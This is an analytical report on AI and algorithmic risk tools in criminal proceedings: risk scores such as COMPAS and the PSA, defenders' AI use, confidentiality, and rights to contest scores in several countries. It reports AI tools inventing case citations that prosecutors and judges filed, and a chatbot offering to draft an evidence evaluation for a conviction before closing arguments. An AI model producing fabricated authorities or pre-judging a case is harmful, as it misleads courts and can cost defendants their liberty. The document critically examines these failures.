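In September 2026, the Defensoría del Pueblo, the state body that runs Colombia's public defender service, gave its defenders a guide to the ethical use of AI. According to Radio Santa Fe's *Defensoría presenta guía sobre el uso ético de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), AI may support the defence but never decide about a person's rights. The guide requires human supervision, checks on the information, data protection and traceability, meaning a record of how the lawyer used the tool. This record is probably the most useful of these requirements to a client, who otherwise can't find out whether a bad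 argument came from the lawyer or from software.

Cooperativa's *La IA obliga a órganos judiciales a ajustar sus políticas de trabajo* (2026) reports that Chile's Supreme Court and the Defensoría Penal Pública, the national defenders' office, both made statements on AI in October 2026. The office had already adopted a binding code of conduct in August, and its secrecy rules matter for any defender who wants to use outside software.

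### Confidential facts and consent

When a defender pastes a client's account into a commercial chatbot, the company holds a copy and may use it for training. Cheong and colleagues warn that the material may fall outside attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps communications between lawyers and clients secret. Prosecutors could then demand it. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that privilege did not protect documents that a fraud defendant had written with the chatbot Claude and later given to his lawyers. The defendant had used Claude on his own initiative, and a lawyer using a secure service under contract has a stronger claim to secrecy. Defenders should probably warn clients at the first meeting not to discuss the case with a chatbot.

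Whether a lawyer needs the client's consent to use AI depends on the tool. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises that a lawyer needs informed consent before entering a client's information into a system that learns from what users type, and that a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Lawyers don't have to mention every use of AI, but they should disclose it if the client asks or if the output will influence an important decision. State bars can adopt or ignore this advice.

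Chile's binding code for public defenders, *Aprueba Código Deontológico para la Defensa Penal Pública* (Defensoría Penal Pública, 2026), allows a defender to reveal confidential information with the client's express, specific and informed approval, which the defender must record. It also allows disclosures that the defence itself implies, such as facts the lawyer has to present in court. A defender might argue that this exception covers sending a recording to a transcription company, but the code permits a disclosure only if no less harmful option is practicable, and only as far as strictly necessary. The argument would be hard to sustain if the office could run the transcription on its own computers. Defenders must also keep clients informed about the defence strategy and the evidence against them, which arguably covers a decision to let software choose which footage the lawyer watches.

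Consent protects a detained client only weakly. Someone who has just met the lawyer and wants to go home is likely to agree to whatever the lawyer proposes, and may reasonably think that refusing means nobody will look at the video. Offices would do better to choose tools that don't require the client to take the risk. Cheong and colleagues recommend open models that run on the office's own machines, since some now work on an ordinary laptop and the tasks defenders care about don't need the strongest systems. Few offices, however, have the technical staff this would require. A vendor's promise of confidentiality is less reliable if its product sends the text on to another company's model.

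A client's consent is not always enough for defenders to use AI on case material. Prosecutors share some unredacted material, such as bank records or warrants that name informants, only under orders that forbid the defence to put it into AI systems. Two interviewees said these orders ruled out even AI transcription.

Chilean Constitutional Court judge Daniela Marzi has called for safeguards on client data when lawyers use AI and warned against letting AI companies set the rules (El Mostrador's *Ministra del TC, Daniela Marzi, plantea la transparencia como regla* (2026)).

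### When the lawyer relied on a faulty tool

The duty of competence makes lawyers responsible for mistakes in their work, whichever tool produced them. The duty of candour forbids false statements to the court and requires lawyers to correct any already made, even if the correction hurts the client. A defender who discovers that a successful release motion cited an invented case therefore has to tell the judge.

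The American Bar Association has said it is conceivable that lawyers will one day need AI to do certain tasks competently. A lawyer with 200 hours of video and no time to watch it is arguably failing the client already, and an imperfect AI search of the footage would be better than none.

The client's remedies are weaker than the lawyer's duties. Someone still in custody can ask for a new bail hearing, which is the quickest and most useful remedy. In federal court, this requires important information the defence did not know about at the first hearing. If the software missed a clip that the lawyer already had, prosecutors can argue the lawyer should have known about it.

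After a conviction, a US client who claims ineffective assistance of counsel must meet the test in Strickland v. Washington (1984) by showing that the lawyer's work was unreasonably poor and that the result would otherwise, with reasonable probability, have been different. Relying on software without checking it might meet the first requirement, but the second is usually harder to meet. In 2024 a federal judge refused a new trial to the rapper Pras Michel, who had argued that his lawyer used an experimental AI program to write a poor closing argument. Because the test concerns the conviction, three unnecessary months in jail caused by a bad release motion will rarely be enough on their own.

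Suing for damages is difficult too, since many states require a client to get the conviction overturned first, and some protect public defenders from such claims. A bar complaint can lead to discipline for the lawyer but won't get the client released.

### The prosecution's tools

Prosecutors usually have more money for software than public defenders. In April 2026 commissioners in Clackamas County, Oregon, were due to vote on a ten-year, $2 million contract with Axon for an AI tool in the district attorney's office (Bartholomew, 2026, *Clackamas County District Attorney’s office looks to spend on new AI tools*). A private lawyer in Washington State who takes public defence cases told Cheong and colleagues about being unable to afford Westlaw, a standard legal database, let alone its AI features.

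Chile's prosecutors use a platform called Fiscal HeredIA to find links between suspects and criminal groups in recordings and documents. Its deputy director, Carla Vairetti, says that it does in one minute per case what takes an expert eight hours, and that it has raised the share of fugitives found in high-profile cases from 3% to 40%. According to La Prensa Austral's *La plataforma que ayuda al Ministerio Público a resolver casos complejos* (2026), it has more than 500 users in 15 regional offices, and the project expects to pass 6,000. These are the project's own figures, and they don't include how often a suggested link is wrong. If the platform connects a client to a gang through one phone call among thousands, the defender has to find the call, listen to it and perhaps hire an expert, which can take days.

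The Defensoría Penal Pública represents more than 90% of accused people in Chile. In *Discurso Cuenta Pública 2026, Gestión 2025*, its head, Verónica Encina Vera (2026), described much larger evidence files, shrinking resources and concern about budget cuts in 2026. The office spent almost all of its 2025 budget of more than 78 billion pesos. *Planillas de Decretos por Programa Periodo 2026* (Dipres, 2026), from the government's budget office, lists changes up to May that added 1.4 billion pesos specifically for a backlog of cases. The changes also took 386 million pesos from running costs and from the external audits the office uses to check the quality of its defence work.

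### Narrowing the gap or excusing it

Supporters think AI helps the weaker side more. Sonday (2025), in *JusticeText*, describes the program as a way to level the playing field, and Cheong and colleagues doubt that public money for staff can keep up with the growth in video. The argument is strongest for footage because police write reports from their own point of view, so anything in the video that contradicts the report is likely to help the defence. A defender without time to watch the video would otherwise never see it. The public defender in Nevada County, California, where prosecutors filed briefs with invented cases, adopted JusticeText after new body cameras affected more than half of the office's cases, according to JusticeText.

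The opposing worry is that governments will treat the software as a substitute for lawyers. Whether clients benefit depends on who gets the time it saves. The lowest saving in Rev's survey is six hours in a 40-hour week. For a lawyer with 525 cases, that would give each client about 34 more minutes a year if the caseload stayed the same. If the state raised the caseload to absorb the saving, the lawyer would take on about 90 more clients, and no client would get more time.

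Even on a generous estimate, the software saves little time compared with the shortage of lawyers. In a 2023 study led by RAND, Nicholas Pace and colleagues recommended nearly 14 hours of a lawyer's time for a low-level misdemeanour. At that rate, 525 cases would need more than three and a half lawyers, and the software frees about 15% of one lawyer's time. Software also can't do much of the work that is going undone, such as finding a client a place in a drug programme. Defenders in Cheong's study wanted more social workers for that.

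In 2026 the public defender of Marion County, Oregon, won a ruling that the state may not impose caseload quotas that prevent effective representation, according to Reduct, which sells video software to the office. A state defending such quotas could argue that AI lets each lawyer handle more cases. Defenders would need their own measurements of how long cases take with AI tools, including the time spent checking their output, to answer that argument.

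## What a defendant may know and contest

A defendant who wants to challenge a risk score or an AI-written document has to find out that somebody used a tool, check its inputs, obtain its method, argue that the result does not fit the case, get the judge's reasons and then appeal. The main human rights treaties don't mention algorithms, so each step depends on an older right. The table lists the relevant articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which most countries have joined, and of the European and American Conventions on Human Rights. The United States has not ratified the American Convention.

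| Step | Right | ICCPR | European | American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find out about the tool | Liberty, including a court's review of the detention | 9(4) | 5(4) | 7(6) |
| Check the inputs | Equality of arms | 14(1) | 5(4), 6(1) | 8(2) |
| Get the method | Time and means to prepare a defence | 14(3)(b) | 6(3)(b) | 8(2)(c) |
| Argue that the result does not fit | Presumption of innocence | 14(2) | 6(2) | 8(2) |
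| Get reasons | Reasoned decision by an impartial judge | 14(1) | 5(3), 6(1) | 8(1) |
| Appeal | Review of detention or conviction | 9(4), 14(5) | 5(4), Protocol 7 | 7(6), 8(2)(h) |

US defendants rely mainly on due process, the guarantee in the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments that the government will not take away a person's liberty without a fair procedure.

Most leading rulings on algorithms come from sentencing hearings and trials, where the defendant has a lawyer and weeks to prepare. It is uncertain how far they apply to a first hearing lasting a few minutes.

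### Finding out about the tool

Defendants can usually find out about a risk score most easily, because staff print it on a report that the judge and the lawyers share. Software that police use earlier in the case is harder to find out about. After a store robbery in New Jersey in 2019, police sent video images to New York City, where facial recognition software suggested Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked out his photograph. In 2023, more than three years after the robbery, a state appeal court ordered prosecutors to give the defence details of the software, including its error rates.

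A judge's own use of AI is the hardest to discover. In September 2025 a defence lawyer in Cali, Colombia, was preparing closing arguments for a man accused of sexual offences against a child. The lawyer found a judgment in the digital case file that already convicted the client and sentenced him to 18 years. It carried the judge's signature and described the closing arguments as though they had taken place. The part that assessed the child's testimony still contained a chatbot's remarks, including an offer to draft an evaluation of the evidence for the ruling. In *STP21973-2025* (2025), Colombia's Supreme Court (Corte Suprema de Justicia) records the trial court's explanation that an employee had uploaded the draft by mistake. The defence learned of the AI use only because the draft was uploaded with the chatbot's remarks still in it.

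In Garcia Alva v. Germany (2001), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 5(4) because a detained suspect's lawyer could not see the file the court had relied on to order the detention. States must give the lawyer whatever information is essential for judging whether the detention is lawful. The case did not involve a score or an AI-written statement, but this duty should cover either one if the judge relied on it.

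At a short hearing, the main obstacle is that nobody asks whether software scored, summarised or wrote anything in the file. A lawyer could ask, but the prosecutor may not know how the police produced their report. Disclosure doesn't always settle the matter either. In the case that Henderson reported, the Arizona trooper disclosed that he had used AI, but the commissioner still could not tell what it had contributed.

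### Checking what went into the score

In *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), the defendant won access to his full scoring report in the Kansas Court of Appeals. Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and the expected sentence was probation. Kansas law allowed the judge to choose stricter supervision only if a questionnaire-based tool, the LSI-R, rated Walls at least a moderate risk, and it rated him high. His lawyer objected that he had no violent record and no drug or alcohol problem, and asked to see the completed assessment, but received only the cover page, with totals under general headings. The trial judge refused to release the rest because the statute covered "diagnostic reports", and in the judge's view only medical staff could diagnose.

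The appeal court vacated the sentence and ordered a new hearing, with Walls given access to every question, answer and score. It held that the assessment was part of the presentence report, which the judge had to share. It also held that Walls was denied due process, because he had no chance to dispute information that the law required the judge to rely on.

The decision has limited reach. The court did not designate it for publication, so it is weak precedent, and it concerned probation conditions. Walls had not requested proprietary material, and the court excluded that from its order. A prosecutor could also argue that judges at a first hearing are free to ignore a risk score, whereas the Kansas judge was not. But a defendant may go to jail as a result of a first hearing, so there is at least as much reason to let them see the answers.

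A defence lawyer with a full PSA report can see its nine answers, but proving one wrong may require a record from another courthouse. In US federal court, the defence can ask to postpone a detention hearing by up to five days, but the defendant stays in jail during that time. A defendant who expects release anyway therefore has good reason not to contest the error, which may still be in the record at the next arrest. The defendant may also have no lawyer to notice the error. In Rothgery v. Gillespie County (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the right to counsel begins at the first appearance before a judge, but it did not hold that a lawyer must be present.

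If a clerk's mistake caused a missed court date, as with the 21-year-old in the earlier example, proving the mistake may not change the score, because the missed date can still count. The lawyer would then have to persuade the judge to discount the score.

### Getting the method and the studies behind it

The best-known ruling on a secret formula is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and using a vehicle without the owner's consent. His presentence report contained COMPAS scores rating him high risk on all three scales, including the pre-trial one. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five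 under supervision.

Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated the tool's weights as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he therefore could not test whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information. A defence expert testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

The state Supreme Court rejected the challenge. It reasoned that Loomis could dispute the scores themselves, that his report listed 21 questions and answers about his record for him to check, and that the judge had seen nothing he had not. But the court restricted the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely live under supervision. They also have to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report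 must carry a written warning that:

- the company keeps the weights secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- nobody had yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population
- the tool's designers did not intend it for sentencing

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017. He had challenged only the use of COMPAS at sentencing, so the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling did not decide whether a judge may use a secret score to detain someone before trial.

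A defendant who finds a wrong answer on a risk assessment form needs the tool's weights to show that the error mattered, even if the judge does not know them either. The PSA's weights are public, so anyone can redo the calculation without the wrong answer. Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner whom the parole board turned down in 2016, found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form but could not show how much it had affected his score. In *Loomis*, the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used the defendant's sex. The state said the tool only compared men with men and women with women, while Loomis said nobody outside the company could know. The court approved the use of sex as a way to improve accuracy without establishing how the tool used it.

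The warnings may have little effect either. Loomis's presentence report already stated that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor still cited his high scores as factors in choosing the sentence, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation.

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping a formula from competitors, but a court can give it to the defence's expert under an order that forbids the expert to share it. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued for this in a 2018 paper against special protection for trade secrets in criminal cases. In State v. Pickett (2021), a New Jersey appeal court similarly ordered that the defence's experts get the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program, under a protective order before the judge decided whether to admit its results. Another objection to disclosure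 is that defendants could game a published formula. This is plausible for a tool that relies on an interview, but a defendant can't change past convictions or missed court dates.

Most defendants can challenge a risk score without the source code, but they need the weights, the cut-offs, a description of the comparison group and any local validation, with results by race and sex. Publishing the formula is therefore not enough. The PSA's weights are public, but a county may have no validation study, or may have one without results by race because its data don't record it.

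In Pickett, the judge had to decide whether the DNA evidence was reliable enough to admit. That question may never come up for a risk score, because the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin or at federal detention hearings. A lawyer at a first hearing also has no time to hire a statistician. A public defender's office could obtain the local study once, have an expert read it, and give every lawyer a page of figures to use in court.

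### Arguing that the score does not fit

In Ewert v. Canada (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five risk tools because the prison service had never checked that they worked for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had breached its statutory duty to take reasonable steps to keep accurate information about prisoners, because it had long known of this concern but had not researched it. His constitutional claims failed, partly because he had not proved that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk.

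Native American defendants in Pennington County, South Dakota, have better evidence than Ewert had, because they can cite the local validation study. Ewert's case was about prison decisions under a Canadian statute and took years, but a lawyer who has the study can make the same argument in a short hearing.

A broader objection is that group statistics can't justify detaining any individual. Loomis argued that COMPAS violated his right to an individual sentence, and his expert compared it with the way car insurers sort drivers. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin quoted an example from the state's corrections department, in which a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision before will score medium or high for violence even without ever having committed a violent offence. The court accepted that scores describe groups, but thought that a score,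 considered alongside everything else, would help a judge reach an individual decision.

The usual reply to the objection is that judges generalise too. A judge who sees two missed court dates and expects a third is generalising from how people with such records tend to behave. The Wisconsin court noted that judges had often relied on intuition to decide questions such as the length of supervision, and warned against conclusions about human nature that merely seem right at the time. Researchers can measure and publish a formula's mistakes, whereas a judge's mistaken rule of thumb, such as giving too much weight to an out-of-state address, may go undetected.

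A defendant can answer a judge's generalisation in the courtroom. If the judge says that people with out-of-state addresses tend not to come back, the lawyer can reply that this client's sister lives two streets away and will drive him to court. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) does not count such facts, so the lawyer has to ask the judge to adjust its estimate.

Suppose that 27% of people with a certain score miss court, so the odds of missing it are 27 to 73. Suppose also that 50% of people who come to court have a relative who has agreed to drive them, compared with 20% of people who miss it. If a defendant with that score has such a relative, the odds are multiplied by 20/50, or 0.4, and fall to 10.8 to 73, a risk of about 13%. The score is a reasonable starting point, and the evidence about the individual cuts the estimate by about half.

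The percentages for the lifts are invented, and courts don't have real ones. A judge has to guess how much a relative's promise is worth, and the evidence on overrides suggests most judges guess badly. The score may already reflect part of the effect, because people with reliable relatives probably have fewer missed court dates on their records.

The objection is therefore a good argument against relying on the score alone, but not against considering it at all. European case law takes a similar position. In Clooth v. Belgium (1991), the European Court of Human Rights required the danger of a further offence to be plausible in the light of the circumstances, particularly the person's history and personality. A PSA score summarises only some of the history. The better objection to the violence flag is that it is usually wrong, which would count equally against a judge's hunch with the same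 success rate.

### Prediction and the presumption of innocence

Critics also argue that predicting crime violates the presumption of innocence, since the state would be holding a person for something that has not happened. Defenders of the tools reply that judges must already assess future risk when deciding on detention, so a score only makes their assessment more accurate.

In the United States, there is a strong reply to the objection that risk scores violate the presumption of innocence. In Bell v. Wolfish (1979), the Supreme Court treated the presumption as a rule about who has to prove what at trial. In Salerno, it upheld detention for dangerousness as regulation rather than punishment, and said that predicting crime was not inherently impossible. A risk score does not estimate whether the defendant committed the charged offence.

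The reply is stronger in some places than others, because courts disagree about which future events can justify detention. The European Convention expressly allows detention to prevent an offence. In Suárez Rosero v. Ecuador (1997), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention, held more narrowly that the presumption of innocence allows detention only as far as necessary to stop the accused from obstructing the investigation or evading justice. On that reading, a failure-to-appear score is relevant to a question the judge may consider, but a new-arrest score arguably isn't. Mexico and Colombia nevertheless allow judges to consider danger to the community.

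Colombia's Supreme Court also understands the presumption of innocence more broadly than the US court does. In the Cali decision, it explained that the state must prove guilt before a court can declare it, and that officials must treat the accused as innocent until then. The protection does not weaken as a case moves from charge to trial.

The presumption of innocence seems most relevant to what goes into a score, such as the points the PSA adds for a pending charge. Judges also count pending charges, but they can ask how strong the accusation is, while the formula adds the same points for a weak charge as for a strong one. The developers could publish how much accuracy the tool would lose without this item, and a court could then decide whether the added accuracy justifies including it.

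Mayson also argued in 2018 that the state should not detain a defendant to prevent a crime unless being a defendant makes a relevant difference, because it could not detain an equally risky person who faces no charges. A common answer is that probable cause gives the state a reason to intervene. But probable cause concerns a past offence, and it doesn't by itself explain why a given risk of a future one should be enough to detain someone. This problem would exist without any algorithm, though a risk percentage on a form makes it harder to avoid.

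### Getting reasons from a human judge

In Buzadji v. Moldova (2016), the European Court of Human Rights held that judges must give relevant and sufficient reasons for detention from the first decision, promptly after the arrest. A decision that gave the tool's recommendation as its only reason would probably fail that test.

In State v. Mercedes (2018), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a recommendation against release based only on the type of offence charged cannot by itself justify detention, except for the few charges where the law presumes detention. A judge can still consider the recommendation alongside other evidence. The ruling has mattered more since the state's 2022 law on recommendations in gun cases.

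Judges can easily satisfy a requirement to give independent reasons on paper. Loomis's judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the appeal court concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight. The judge may have been right, but people are poor at knowing what influenced them. In the Dane County trial, the score seems to have changed some decisions, but nobody could have identified which ones from the judge's reasons. Judges could make such claims testable by recording a provisional decision before seeing the score, as with AI drafts.

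Colombia's Constitutional Court applied a similar test to a language model in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), a health care case. A mother had gone to court to stop her son's insurer from charging for his autism treatment. In January 2023 the appeal judge ruled in the boy's favour. The ruling included the judge's questions to ChatGPT and its answers.

The Constitutional Court found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting ChatGPT. A decision made by AI without a judge's own assessment would be invalid. The court inferred that the judge had decided first largely from the structure of the judge's ruling, which set out the law and the conclusion before the chatbot's answers. That is weak evidence, since judges don't necessarily write a ruling in the order they reasoned.

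The court based the requirement of a human judge on the rights to a "natural judge" (one whom the law designated in advance), to genuine reasons, and to have the judge personally handle the evidence. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which administers Colombia's courts, explains in its guide to the ruling that this last right covers deciding whether evidence is lawful, relevant and useful. Judges make these decisions at intermediate hearings, so the ruling is relevant there even though the case was not a criminal one.

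According to the guide, a judge who uses AI must tell the parties and explain why the judge is competent to use it, what the tool can and can't do, what data went in, where the output appears in the ruling and why using AI was necessary. Judges may ask a general-purpose chatbot for descriptive information but may not ask it how to resolve the case. These disclosures would give a defendant nearly everything they need for a challenge, but a judge with dozens of first hearings in a day is unlikely to write them all down. The court warned that checking a general-purpose tool could add to judges' work.

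There was also no penalty when the health-care judge only partially disclosed the use of ChatGPT and included information that was not entirely accurate, and the ruling stood. Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks whether the judge who signs an AI-assisted ruling or the program's creator is responsible for its errors. In Colombia, the judge must verify the output.

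The defendant in Cali eventually got the judge removed from his case. Two trial-level courts had rejected his request, accepting that she had neither reviewed nor changed the draft, and a regional court had refused to intervene. In December 2025 the Corte Suprema de Justicia overruled them, holding that drafting a conviction before closing arguments treats the accused as guilty and would make a reasonable observer doubt the judge's impartiality. It gave the case to the next judge but did not annul the trial, so someone who had not heard the witnesses would decide it.

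The court would probably have removed the judge even if an employee had written the same draft without AI. It noted that the judiciary's rules forbid AI to replace a judge's assessment of evidence, and found that the chatbot's analysis, which was aimed at a conviction, went far beyond permitted uses. But it only urged the trial court to follow those rules in future. The ruling is more useful against early drafts in general, which language models make much quicker to produce.

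### Appealing

Pre-trial detention often ends before an appeal court can rule on it. In Murphy v. Hunt (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant's claim to bail was moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide, because a jury had already convicted him.

The same problem came up in 2026, when a man challenged his immigration detention in federal court. According to Law & Crime, the government's answer cited a decision that apparently does not exist for the rule that courts may not second-guess an immigration judge's decision on bond. The government then granted him bond, so the judge dismissed his challenge as moot and dealt with the citation separately. Techdirt's *DOJ Now Citing Fake AI-Generated Cases To Keep ICE Detainees Locked Up* (2026) attributes the citation to AI, which is likely, although the error alone doesn't prove it.

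Defendants who get a ruling may still have to show that the error made a difference. Johnson (2026) reports in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* that prosecutors filed briefs with invented citations, and that the California Supreme Court wanted the appeal court to consider investigating whether the errors had affected the cases. Such an effect is hard to show if the judge never mentioned the brief.

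Hannah Payne, the defendant in the Supreme Court of Georgia case *Payne v. State* (2026), was serving life plus 13 years for murder and other offences when she asked for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, filed a brief citing cases that did not exist and others that did not support her argument. She also prepared most of the order denying Payne's request, and the judge adopted much of it, including the fabricated citations.

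In May 2026 the state Supreme Court vacated the order and told the trial court to write its own, Law & Crime reports. The court also suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months (Bloomberg Government, *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs*, 2026). The justices urged trial judges to remember, when reviewing proposed orders, that lawyers may have used AI to write them (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2026). A bail order drafted by a prosecutor could have the same defect, but the defendant would have to find it while in jail.

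Payne won a new order, not a new trial, and the same trial court could deny her request again with real citations. A US federal appeal court went further in October 2026, in a civil case over a Mississippi law on diversity programmes. It vacated an injunction by Judge Henry Wingate and gave the case to another judge because his orders contained fabricated material (Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). Wingate was one of the two federal judges who had withdrawn error-filled rulings in 2025. For a defendant in custody, a new judge is probably the better remedy, since a judge who has already ruled against them may correct the citations and change nothing else. But reassignment can take longer, because the new judge must read the whole file.

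## How jurisdictions differ in the tools and rules they allow

Lawmakers and courts that have regulated AI in criminal hearings have nearly always required a human to make the final decision. They differ on whether a judge may see a prediction about the defendant, and on who must check that the prediction is reliable.

### Scores in US state law

Petis (2026), who directs criminal justice policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Hawaii legislators that 23 states use pre-trial risk assessment. The University of Oxford's count of all 50 states probably includes those where only some counties use a score, whereas Petis was comparing state bail laws. Petis also counted only ten states with statewide pre-trial services to calculate the scores and supervise released defendants.

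Oklahoma is the latest state to require risk scores. According to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Public Protection Act Signed into Law* (2026), courts must consider validated risk assessments when they set release conditions from January 1, 2027, and the state will have to report on reoffending and other pre-trial outcomes. Under the spring version of the bill, summarised in LegiPlex's *Oklahoma Senate Bill SB1618* (2026), the defence could get the results on request, and a judge could not base a release decision on them alone. *States Rapidly Advancing Wide-Ranging Bail Reform* (2026), from ALEC, a group that drafts conservative model laws, adds that courts would have to document any departure from the assessment.

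Requiring judges to document when they override a score makes overrides easier to see, but it adds work only for the judges who override. A judge with forty cases on the list may follow the score to save time. This pressure may be weak, though, because Kentucky had a similar requirement and the effect of its law still faded. Access on request is a weak protection because a defendant without a lawyer at the first hearing is unlikely to know there is anything to request.

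Illinois judges may use a regularly validated risk-assessment tool, but not as the sole basis for denying release. If they use one, the defence must receive the scoring system and the information behind the result, and the defendant may challenge the tool's validity with evidence. Idaho went furthest in limiting secrecy. In 2019 it opened the data and documents behind pre-trial tools to public inspection and barred developers from using trade secrets to withhold them. Under a rule like Idaho's, Eric Loomis would have had access to the COMPAS weights whose secrecy he unsuccessfully challenged.

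The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) covers any algorithm that analyses data and produces recommendations or predictions, including a simple points sheet. It requires a human to decide on pre-trial detention or release, and makes a tool's output "subject to any challenge or objection permitted by law". That wording creates no new right, so a defendant who could not get a tool's weights before 2025 still cannot get them under this section.

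In 2021, Texas took the opposite approach to Oklahoma's. Its judges receive a statewide public safety report on the defendant's criminal history, but the law bars the report from including a score or a bail recommendation. Some Texas counties have used their own scores.

California's rules focus on testing. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*, each pretrial agency that uses a tool had to validate it by July 2021 and must revalidate it at least every three years. The agencies publish information about their tools, and the council reports each year on outcomes and possible bias in state-funded programmes.

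Three years of data may not be enough for a small county to tell whether a tool works for each ethnic group. Suppose a county releases 1,000 people a year and 5% of them are arrested for violence. After three years it has 150 such cases. If one ethnic group makes up a tenth of defendants and has the same arrest rate, about 15 of the cases come from that group, and a violence flag that catches 30% would have caught four or five of them. That is too few to tell whether the flag works for that group. Several small counties would have to combine their data, but this would show the tool's average performance, which may differ from its performance in any one of them.

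### The politics of cash bail

Opponents of cash bail once promoted risk scores as its replacement, arguing that judges who could see which defendants were likely to return to court would not need to ask for money. California passed a law in 2018 to replace cash bail with risk scores statewide, but voters rejected it in 2020 by about 56% to 44%. The bail industry campaigned against it, as did some civil rights groups, which feared that the scores would reproduce racial bias and increase detention.

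Illinois abolished money bail in September 2023 and did not centre its new system on a risk score. Prosecutors must request detention, and a judge rules after a hearing. The Coalition to End Money Bond's *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect* (2026) reports that fewer people are in jail before trial than in 2023 and that judges spend more time on each case. The coalition campaigned for the law, so its overall verdict is predictable, but others can easily check the jail population.

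Elsewhere, political opinion has turned against release without payment. The Marshall Project (2026) reports that Donald Trump attacked "cashless bail" in his State of the Union address in February, and that similar rhetoric helped produce a constitutional amendment and several new laws in Texas. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes a federal bill that would require the Justice Department to publish a yearly list of places that allow release without cash or a secured bond for certain offences, including burglary and assault. A county that used an accurate risk score to release only its lowest-risk defendants without payment could still appear on the list.

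These changes have not reached every court. Harris County, Texas, stopped requiring cash bail for most minor offences under a 2019 settlement. The policy survived a legal challenge in October, according to *Harris County’s cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld* (Nguyen, 2026).

The most important change for risk scores is the move towards detention without bail. Indiana's constitution used to allow this only for murder and treason. In November 2026, voters approved an amendment (Kelly, *Voters change Indiana’s Constitution — twice*, 2026), with 59% in favour (WRSW, *Election update*, 2026). Judges can now deny bail to people who pose a substantial risk to public safety (R Street Institute, *A Bail Win Overlooked in the Midterms*, 2026). Tennessee passed a similar measure in 2026, and Texas did so in 2025.

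R Street supports the Indiana amendment because it bases pretrial release on risk instead of wealth. Under the old rule, a dangerous defendant with money could pay for his release, while a harmless one without money stayed in jail. R Street also cites a 2025 research review finding that cash bail does little to prevent missed court dates or new arrests. This is a good argument against cash bail but a weaker one for detention, because the case for detention depends on judges being able to identify dangerous defendants.

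R Street's figures suggest that this will be hard. About 95% of Indiana defendants released without cash bail had no new arrest before their case ended, although the state's report warns about the quality of its data. Current tools typically flag defendants who are later arrested at about four times the rate they flag those who aren't. With a 5% arrest rate, only about one in six flagged defendants would be arrested, even counting arrests of any kind and not only violent ones. The defendants Indiana prosecutors ask judges to detain will probably be riskier than the average released person, so flags for them should be right more often. Still, the amendment calls for a prediction that neither judges nor the tools make well.

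Some states have moved away from prediction. ALEC reports that West Virginia now prohibits release on a simple promise to return in felony cases, which in effect requires money bail. A low risk score does little to help a felony defendant there, because the charge rules out the cheapest form of release.

### Colombia's PRiSMA

In Colombia, the Prosecutor General's Office began PRiSMA in 2016 to help prosecutors decide whether to ask a judge for preventive detention, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Colombia* (2026). It applied machine learning to police and prosecution data on six million people with criminal records to produce a score predicting whether the accused would reoffend. Prosecutors downloaded the result as a PDF that also listed the person's earlier arrests, cases and time in custody. The higher the score, the stricter the measure it supported.

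The prosecutor still decided what to request and a judge ruled on it, but the score could affect the case before the defence had any chance to respond. If prosecutors ask for detention more often in high-score cases, judges receive more detention requests for those defendants, even if the judges never read a score. To discover the score's influence, a defendant would have to ask how the prosecutor had chosen the request, and few would think to do so.

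The office suspended PRiSMA because of a high risk of bias, and the project was still on standby in March 2026. The Blavatnik School's account gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear whether the tool predicted badly, treated groups differently, or mainly worried officials because of its inputs. Those inputs included earlier arrests, which raise the same problem of uneven policing that arose in the COMPAS dispute.

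### The Dutch probation tool

The Dutch tool, OxRec, shows that a well-validated tool can still have bad software. Seena Fazel and colleagues at the University of Oxford developed it using data on 47,326 prisoners released in Sweden, and published it in 2016. It estimates the chance of violent reoffending within one or two years. Unlike the PSA, it uses social factors such as income, education and neighbourhood deprivation.

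In 2018, Dutch probation officers began using OxRec to advise prosecutors and judges, including on whether to release a suspect from pre-trial detention under conditions. The officers combined the OxRec result with an interview and their professional judgement, so the court received a written report rather than just a number.

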